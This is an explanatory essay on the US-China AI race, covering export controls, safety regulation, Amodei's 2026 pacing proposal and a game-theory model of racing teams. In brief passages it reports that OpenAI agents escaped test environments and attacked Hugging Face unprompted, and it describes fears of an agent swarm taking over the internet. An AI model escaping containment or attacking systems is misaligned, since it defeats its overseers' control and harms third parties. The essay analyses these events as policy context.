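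Chan is also one of RAND's co-authors, so the two assessments are not independent. Spending is consistent with their view. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But Chinese companies have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips, so their lower spending doesn't prove that they or their government want less.

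Chan does see a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but one meant to make the country's chip supply largely self-sufficient. Chinese-made chips had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. So when the American commission proposed a crash programme for AGI, China's nearest equivalent was an effort to replace technology that the United States had restricted.

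China's leaders nevertheless describe AI as a matter of security and national strength. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology, urged the Politburo to master high-end chips and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing the development of others. China's version of the argument thus emphasizes resisting containment more, and the best evidence for it is American export controls.

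China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to RAND, and its leaders want military as well as economic benefits. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building AGI. The rivalry is real, but a government can compete for markets and better weapons without trying to reach superintelligence first.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that Beijing would mobilise once it "wakes up to AGI", after seeing what American models could do. He did not claim that it was already racing. According to Chan, Beijing had still not mobilised almost two years later. But the prediction has no deadline, and Abiri points out that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and rule changes. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos Preview to a Gatling gun facing an opponent still sharpening swords. If China's leaders came to share that view, Aschenbrenner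 could still prove right.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that both an AI race and the rhetoric about one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar argument about *Situational Awareness*, saying that Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by presenting superintelligence as a threat to one nation from another. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to eliminate existential threats in the 20th century because they treated them as problems of national security rather than of humanity's survival.

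The chip controls, imposed to preserve an American lead, did make China compete harder, at least in chips. Chan told Congress that the restrictions on Huawei and the 2022 and 2023 rules "sent shockwaves" through China's party-state and made chip self-sufficiency a priority. But Beijing was reacting more to lost supplies than to American rhetoric, and as Anthropic notes, it had launched its main chip programmes years earlier. Aschenbrenner would add that Beijing could not have been kept calm by American silence, since it can see the models for itself. The critics have a stronger case about the effects in Washington, where politicians and companies have repeatedly used the race as an argument against regulation.

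### Whether leading makes AI safer

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue that a large lead is good for safety. Aschenbrenner writes that with a two-month lead, the United States would have "no margin at all" and would rush to build systems it might not control. With a two-year lead, it could use part of that lead for safety, for example by delaying six months at a critical point or by moving computing power from capabilities to safety research. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies to release models early and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

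Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that American developers do more to prevent misuse, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligent system, which is the danger Aschenbrenner wants the extra months to address.

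A lead over China also does not slow the race among American companies. Even if the best American models were a year ahead of Moonshot's, Anthropic could not stop for six months without falling behind OpenAI and Google, unless they stopped too. The government could require all of them to slow down together, but that would be a far stricter regulation than any the United States has adopted. The safety argument for a lead therefore depends on rules that people often oppose by citing the race with China. Amodei's 2026 call to slow down faces the same difficulty.

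Aschenbrenner considers a treaty with China "fanciful" as a way out of the race. He argues that if a few months' lead can be decisive, a country that secretly breaks the agreement could win before the other reacts. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s, by contrast, left both sides with thousands of weapons, so neither side could gain much by cheating. He proposes instead that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. China would accept limits on dangerous technology in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

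That deal requires China to trust a promise from a country it could no longer resist. Aschenbrenner also expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike in this period, because a losing country would have little time to disable its rival's data centres. A growing American lead could thus raise the risk of war while creating room for safety work. He still considers a large lead safer than a close race.

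### The cost to safety rules

Abiri's main target is what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that states should put off safety rules until they have won the race. His examples show politicians and companies making the connection explicitly:

- January 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to "American technological leadership".
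- March 2025: OpenAI warned the White House that state AI laws could hinder competitiveness and undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.
- May 2025: the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

In the same submission, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI would save money and legal trouble if Congress overrode state laws, so it had a commercial reason to present those laws as a security risk. The companies that praised the Action Plan had similar reasons. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the head of the software company Box welcomed the plan's mission to win the race by "removing roadblocks".

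China may also have loosened regulation to compete. In July 2023 its regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules for generative AI, and some scholars link this to the race with the United States. China kept security assessments and political content rules, so it gave up less regulation than the comparison with Washington might suggest. Abiri also blames the rivalry for weak international agreements. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both countries signed, governments made no firm commitment except to meet again.

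Dropping a rule helps in a race only if the rule slows developers down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If 2% means 2% less effective compute, that is about three days of lead at the Institute for Progress's conversion rate. The estimate is rough, but even an effect ten times larger would be about a month. Testing and disclosure rules are therefore unlikely to make a country lose its lead. A rule that delayed every new model by three months would matter more, at least to the companies and agencies waiting to use those models.

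Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation by giving companies clear rules and investors more confidence. This claim is less convincing, since much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. But the Regulation Sacrifice can be rejected without it, because if safety rules cause a delay of only days or weeks, even a modest reduction in risk justifies them.

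National security can also be an argument for restricting American developers. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that powerful AI was a matter of national security. A month later, the government switched off Anthropic's best products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing the danger that foreign military intelligence would gain access to them. The order restricted Anthropic more severely than any of the state laws that OpenAI and Google had complained about.

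### Denying chips and selling them

The argument for an American lead has also been used to justify both tighter and looser chip controls. Sullivan's speech stated the principle behind the first broad controls. When Trump and Sacks defended H200 sales three years later, they also said they were protecting America's lead. The January 2026 rule nearly restored the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, since it let China buy chips a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell but not Blackwell itself. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach counts the looser controls among the developments that went against Aschenbrenner's forecast of a growing security response.

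The two sides mean different things by a lead. One means the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which narrows with every H200 sold to a Chinese developer. The other means the share of the world's AI that runs on American technology, which falls whenever a customer switches to Huawei. The Action Plan supports both readings, because it calls for stricter chip controls and a larger American ecosystem.

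Chan's testimony contains some of the best evidence for the market-share view. He told Congress that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but pushed developers to work with Huawei and Cambricon on a "closed AI development loop" without American technology. Huawei's newest chips are more compatible with Nvidia's software, which makes switching to them easier. Even so, Chan recommended keeping selective controls and putting most of the effort into American AI itself, and he did not conclude that the United States should sell China its best chips.

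Anthropic argues, contrary to the market-share argument, that American companies could lose customers elsewhere by selling chips to China. In its worse scenario, American chips serve China's home market, which frees older Chinese chips for data centres that Huawei and Alibaba build across the developing world. This is consistent with the present shortage of Huawei's chips, but the argument would be weaker if Huawei could make enough for both markets.

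Each company's view of the national interest matches its commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with cheaper Chinese ones, so it gains if Chinese developers have fewer chips and cannot distil Claude. It also needs chips, and every chip that goes to China is one that an American developer cannot use. Nvidia expected the 2025 restrictions on the H20 to cost it $8 billion of sales in one quarter, and it gains from the view that selling to China preserves American leadership. When Aschenbrenner published his thesis, he was raising money for an investment fund based on it, as Lawfare noted. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners who called for a Manhattan Project, advised the head of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts, according to a Reuters report quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*.

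None of this makes their arguments wrong, and Anthropic's support for the controls is consistent with its published views on safety. But Anthropic and Nvidia both invoke American leadership to support opposite policies, so the appeal to leadership does not help to decide between them. Useful evidence would show how many chips Huawei can make, how much compute each sale adds, and by how many months that compute advances the buyer's AI capabilities.

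## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the AI industry, including his own company, to slow down. He proposed outside inspectors for every frontier developer, then joint limits for companies in democracies, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments. He also asked for tighter export controls on China, because he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump and the Chinese state press attacked him for opposite reasons.

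### Amodei's three steps

Employees of the frontier developers had raised the idea in July, when 1,224 of them signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

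*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing frontier AI development for two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

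His plan does not stop training. It has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives outside specialists, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, as supervisors do inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
- Democratic coordination: developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this might break competition law, so it needs government support.
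- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Export controls matter most for the second step. Amodei wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have", in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

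If American developers have a seven-month lead and work at half their normal speed while Chinese developers continue as before, the lead lasts 14 months. In that time, American models improve as much as they normally would in seven months, so safety researchers gain seven months. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 28 months, but researchers still gain seven months.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the present lead of six to seven months would not allow that long a delay. So he wants to widen the lead, mostly through the chip controls and the measures against distillation that Anthropic had proposed in May. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects a wider lead over the next three to five years to give both countries more room to negotiate limits. But he expects the danger within a year, so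 any early slowdown would have to use up the existing lead. Export controls would mostly make later slowdowns possible.

### Support from rivals, attacks from two governments

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. A day later, he said companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" and recommended his own plan for an industry standards body. Of the three, only Altman made a new commitment, which covered inspection but did not set a particular speed of development.

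David Sacks asked why companies that wanted to slow down didn't do so, and said that demanding regulation first would "look like blackmail". A fair answer is that any company that stopped alone would lose its place in the race. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the leading developers "a cartel by any other name". His objection is stronger, at least against the second step, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are agreeing to compete less.

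Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he called the opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*). His administration later moved some way towards Amodei's position. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) notes that a White House accord had recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

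The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to keep China out of AI governance. It argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made a similar attack. Two days later, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) reported Chinese experts' view that Amodei and his American opponents both wanted to contain China.

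Beijing would benefit from looser controls, so its press is hardly neutral, but the passage it objected to does appear in the essay. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Amodei's claim that a country can slow down only by as much as it leads has a close parallel in game theory. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. The model has five parts:

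- Skill: each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
- Safety: each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- Speed: precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- Risk: the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity: a team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. At *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

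The paper works out what each team does when every team responds as well as it can to the others. Each team's choice depends on what the teams know.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin matters. Call its lead over the runner-up Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety below *s* − Δ. That is worth doing only if it still prefers its own riskier victory to the leader's safer one, which it values at (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal:

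safety of the leader = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

If nobody knows any capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same level:

safety of each team = μ ÷ (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

More teams make this worse because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With ten rivals it probably won't win, so being careless does it little harm on average but still improves its chances of winning.

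In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. A team's safety level is *c* ÷ ((*n* − 1) × *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so the least capable teams take the greatest risks.

These formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
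| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts and are more useful when compared with each other. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information raises the risk, and they emphasised this finding. In every row, the risk is lowest when companies know nobody's position, including their own. Whether knowing only their own position is riskier than knowing everybody's depends on the other numbers.

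Extra teams usually raise the risk too. But when enmity is very low and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can slightly lower it, because the winner is likely to be more skilled and can take more precautions without losing the race.

### What a new country adds to the race

After DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. In the model, adding a fifth team raises the risk from 50% to 60% when no team knows its own or any other team's capability. Doubling enmity among the original four teams raises it from 50% to 75%. A new country entering the race can both add a team and increase enmity, because governments that treat AI as decisive for national power will mind losing to a foreign rival more than OpenAI minds losing to Google.

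An entrant's effect also depends on how far behind the leader it is. If capabilities are public, a French developer two years behind changes nothing, because it couldn't overtake the leader even by abandoning safety altogether. A Chinese developer only six months behind might be able to overtake the leader by doing so.

Under the formula Δ ÷ *e*, Amodei's limit holds when enmity is 1, because the leader can then use exactly its lead for safety. At 0.5, it could use twice its lead, since the follower would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly. A country can therefore increase how much it can do on safety by widening its lead, which export controls are meant to do, or by making its rival less afraid of losing.

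The same reasoning applies to rivals with different levels of enmity. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of an American competitor with an enmity of 0.2, and 6.5 months ahead of a Chinese one with an enmity of 1. If each month of lead allows one month of precautions against a rival with an enmity of 1, the American rival limits the leader to five months of precautions and the Chinese rival limits it to 6.5. Widening the lead over China would then achieve nothing until the American companies agreed to slow down together. Amodei's second step therefore has to come before most of the benefit he expects from the controls.

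The model's race has a single finish line, but real developers release one AI system after another, and the follower stays in the race. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in practice a runner-up with a badly controlled swarm of agents could cause one too. The model also assumes that every precaution reduces speed and that each team's capability is independent of the others'. Two recent analyses of whether the United States can safely slow down dispute these last two assumptions.

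### Forethought's case that compute is the real lead

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute used for it, while continuing to deploy AI widely. Parrack accepts the safety case for pacing and asks only how much it would weaken the United States strategically. Parrack argues that America's most valuable advantage is its multiyear lead in compute, about 9 to 1 over China, rather than its lead of some months in research, and that a country that paced its research would keep all its chips.

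More compute also makes research faster, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. This speedup is roughly the square root of the compute ratio. The American developer could use twice as much research compute as its rival, still do research about 1.4 times as fast, and have 43% of its compute left for safety and security.

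The rest of the advantage is in deployment. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, and China puts half a unit into research. If American developers together matched that, they would have 8.5 units left for running AI in the economy and the military, compared with China's half unit, which gives Parrack's ratio of 17 to 1. If each of the five American frontier developers separately used half a unit for research, the ratio would still be 13 to 1.

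Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow developers much. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of which more careful development might have avoided. This is evidence that recklessness can slow a developer down, but it doesn't show that a developer with fewer accidents would lose no time by holding back. A more certain benefit of pacing is time to protect model weights and research secrets from foreign spies. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy it overnight.

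Parrack considers three objections. The first and most serious is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not, which would reverse the comparison between single developers. ChinaTalk's April estimate gives all Chinese companies together 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But pooling all of that compute would take chips away from Chinese users, and the United States would keep its national advantage in deployment. American developers might also pool some of their research compute if the government allowed it.

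The second objection is that export controls could fail while the United States is slowing its development. The United States would keep a large lead in compute even with considerable leakage. The 879,000 advanced chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 would add about a fifth to the Institute for Progress's October estimate of Chinese compute, reducing the ratio from 9 to 1 to about 7.5 to 1. Several years of such sales, or a breakthrough in Chinese memory production, could reduce it much further.

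Finally, the United States might misjudge its position and fall behind. If research is 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, an American developer that was three months behind could return to full speed and catch up in a little over three months. That is reassuring only if the US government noticed the gap and China could do nothing irreversible in the meantime. The gap might go unnoticed, because a government could hide its lead by releasing its best models late or not at all.

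A developer whose research is 1.9 times as fast as its rival's should gain almost 11 months on that rival every year, yet the American lead has averaged about seven months in Epoch AI's data. Either compute helps research less than Parrack supposes, or something else helps Chinese developers keep up.

### Why one analysis says 9 and another 16

Parrack's 9-to-1 ratio compares countries, while the Institute for Progress's 16-fold figure, which ChinaTalk also uses, compares the two countries' leading developers. 80,000 Hours, however, presents the 16-fold figure as a comparison of the countries.

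The ratios of 9 and 16 could both be right. A national ratio of 9 becomes a ratio of 16 between leading developers if the American developers control a share of their country's compute that is 1.8 times as large as the Chinese developers' share of theirs. Parrack's figure of 3.5 is harder to reconcile with these. It compares one American developer with one Chinese developer, and the ratio between whole groups could reach 16 only if the American group had four or five times as many members of similar size. Parrack was probably using one of the better-equipped Chinese companies for the comparison.

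Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute also vary. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House report that put the American share of the world's compute at 74%. ChinaTalk's April estimate put China's share at about an eighth, which would make the ratio roughly 6 to 1. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, ratios of 6, 9 and 16 correspond to leads of about 8, 10 and 13 months. Because a lead grows only with the logarithm of compute, differences between these ratios have a limited effect on the estimated lead.

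### If followers slow when the leader does

In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk argues that when the leader slows down, the follower slows too because it has less to draft behind. "Drafting" is ChinaTalk's term for distillation and the other advantages of following a leader. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, Chinese developers would trail by 13 to 14 months instead of six or seven.

This contradicts the assumption behind Amodei's limit, that Chinese developers would continue at full speed. It also strengthens the case for American rules that don't wait for an agreement with China. But it would not protect a lead during a complete halt, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up, and then any progress of their own would put them ahead.

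ChinaTalk compares two ways of slowing down. The first limits inputs, such as the compute that developers may use or the work they may hand to AI researchers. ChinaTalk expects these limits to reduce the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. Since each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, a developer that halves its compute loses much less than half its progress. Under the 3.25-month rule, it falls back 3.25 months, which is half of a 6.5-month lead. Cutting compute by three-quarters would eliminate the entire lead, unless drafting became less valuable at the same time.

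The second way is for developers to keep building at full speed but hold each model back longer for safety tests before release. Suppose drafting saves Chinese developers six months, and American developers hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese developers then have to learn from models that are six months older, so the true gap should stay about the same and might widen. It would look smaller to the public because the best American models would be unreleased.

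Delaying releases is better for the lead but does little about the danger that worries Amodei most. It doesn't slow recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies. Parrack notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's test environments. A longer wait before release protects the public from misuse of a finished model, but it would not have contained those agents. ChinaTalk itself says that delayed release is not pacing and suggests combining it with limits on inputs.

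The size of the drafting effect is uncertain, and American defences are changing it. OpenAI reports that testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before its new safeguards and less than 1% afterwards. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. The defences also protect programming, the skill most useful for automating AI research, less well than other skills.

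If defences against distillation succeed, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on American progress and so will slow less when the United States slows down. Amodei's plan depends on blocking distillation, while ChinaTalk's argument depends partly on Chinese developers still benefiting from it, so the United States can't get the full benefit of both.

ChinaTalk argues that developers with more compute can test more ideas, and that China's best efficiency methods spread to American companies as well. This counts against the objection that Chinese developers get more out of each chip and so don't need to draw on the leaders' advances. The observed American lead also counts against it, because if Chinese developers could improve just as fast on their own, at least one of them should have taken a clear lead in general capability by now.

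### How far ahead is far enough?

Even if the United States has a large enough lead to slow down, it may never decide that it does. Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, and getting no clear answer. Amodei himself wants the lead to be "as large as possible", nearly the same phrase Jake Sullivan used about chips in 2022. That target doesn't specify a size at which a government could say the lead is large enough.

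Qian attributes this to a habit of adding China's other strengths to the comparison whenever its models turn out to be behind. One is talent, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Another is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. A third is data, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms rarely share what they have. Qian argues that none of these strengths would let China overtake the United States during a limited slowdown.

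The reactions to Amodei's essay support Qian. Sacks has said the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Trump wrote in September that it was leading "by a lot" and also rejected a slowdown. If both a small lead and a large one are reasons to keep going, the size of the lead doesn't decide whether to slow down.

A government could avoid this by committing in advance, for instance, to use three months of any lead longer than six months to slow development. It would first have to define how it measures a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities count, how large a difference would change what an army can do, and how long that difference would last. A lead in finding software flaws might justify considerable caution about slowing down, but a lead of a few points on a general index would not.

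In his November essay, Amodei did not say how large a lead would be sufficient either. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answered that the United States has other ways of restraining China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He proposed a law with five parts, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and supported the three chip measures in the defence bill. His answer improves on "as large as possible" because it treats the present lead as enough to start with.

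### Export controls and an agreement with China

Amodei's third step requires Beijing's cooperation, which the export controls could make more or less likely. Amodei hopes a larger lead will make negotiation easier. A country that is behind could gain from a deal that also slows the leader, and a leader with a comfortable margin can risk offering one.

But a large American lead might provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. McFaul writes in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that trade with the United States and the rest of the world makes a war over Taiwan more expensive for China. He therefore favours limiting technology that threatens American security but opposes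 cutting economic ties altogether.

In the race model, this is a dispute about how the controls affect Δ ÷ *e*, the U.S. lead divided by China's enmity. If the controls doubled the lead from 6.5 to 13 months but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the United States could spend 13 months on safety with or without them, and both countries would be more afraid of losing. Nobody has measured enmity, so the model can't settle the dispute, but it does show that a longer lead alone doesn't prove that the controls allow more time for safety.

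Events so far suggest that narrow cooperation can survive the controls. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The visit came after four years of chip restrictions and within two weeks of the Global Times editorial. But a hotline doesn't reduce either side's capabilities, so it is weak evidence of whether China would accept a limit on its developers.

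Amodei would start with similar agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and tests of powerful models before release. Both countries gain from these regardless of which is ahead. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder, and a broad slowdown harder still, because the reward for secretly breaking it could be enormous. According to Kumari, he wants any agreement to have strong verification or be narrow enough that a violation would not bring a decisive military advantage.

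The broader agreements face the same difficulty as Belfield's proposed safety regime, because China has little reason to accept limits while the United States withholds the best chips. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls", so he would not offer China chips in exchange for limits. Keeping the controls protects the US lead if talks fail, but also makes the talks more likely to fail.

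In a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute calls for the United Nations to begin work on verification now, and for a body that belongs to no single coalition to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. This proposal would address Beijing's complaint about exclusion, but it would also require both governments to open their most valuable projects to foreign inspectors. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step are only beginning to test whether companies will open their projects to inspectors at home.

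How much an agreement with Beijing matters depends partly on whether ChinaTalk is right about drafting, that is, whether Chinese developers slow down when American ones do. If they do, the United States can gain time without Beijing's consent, and any diplomatic damage from the controls is easier to accept. But Chinese developers would still reach the dangerous capabilities eventually, and American rules would not bind them.
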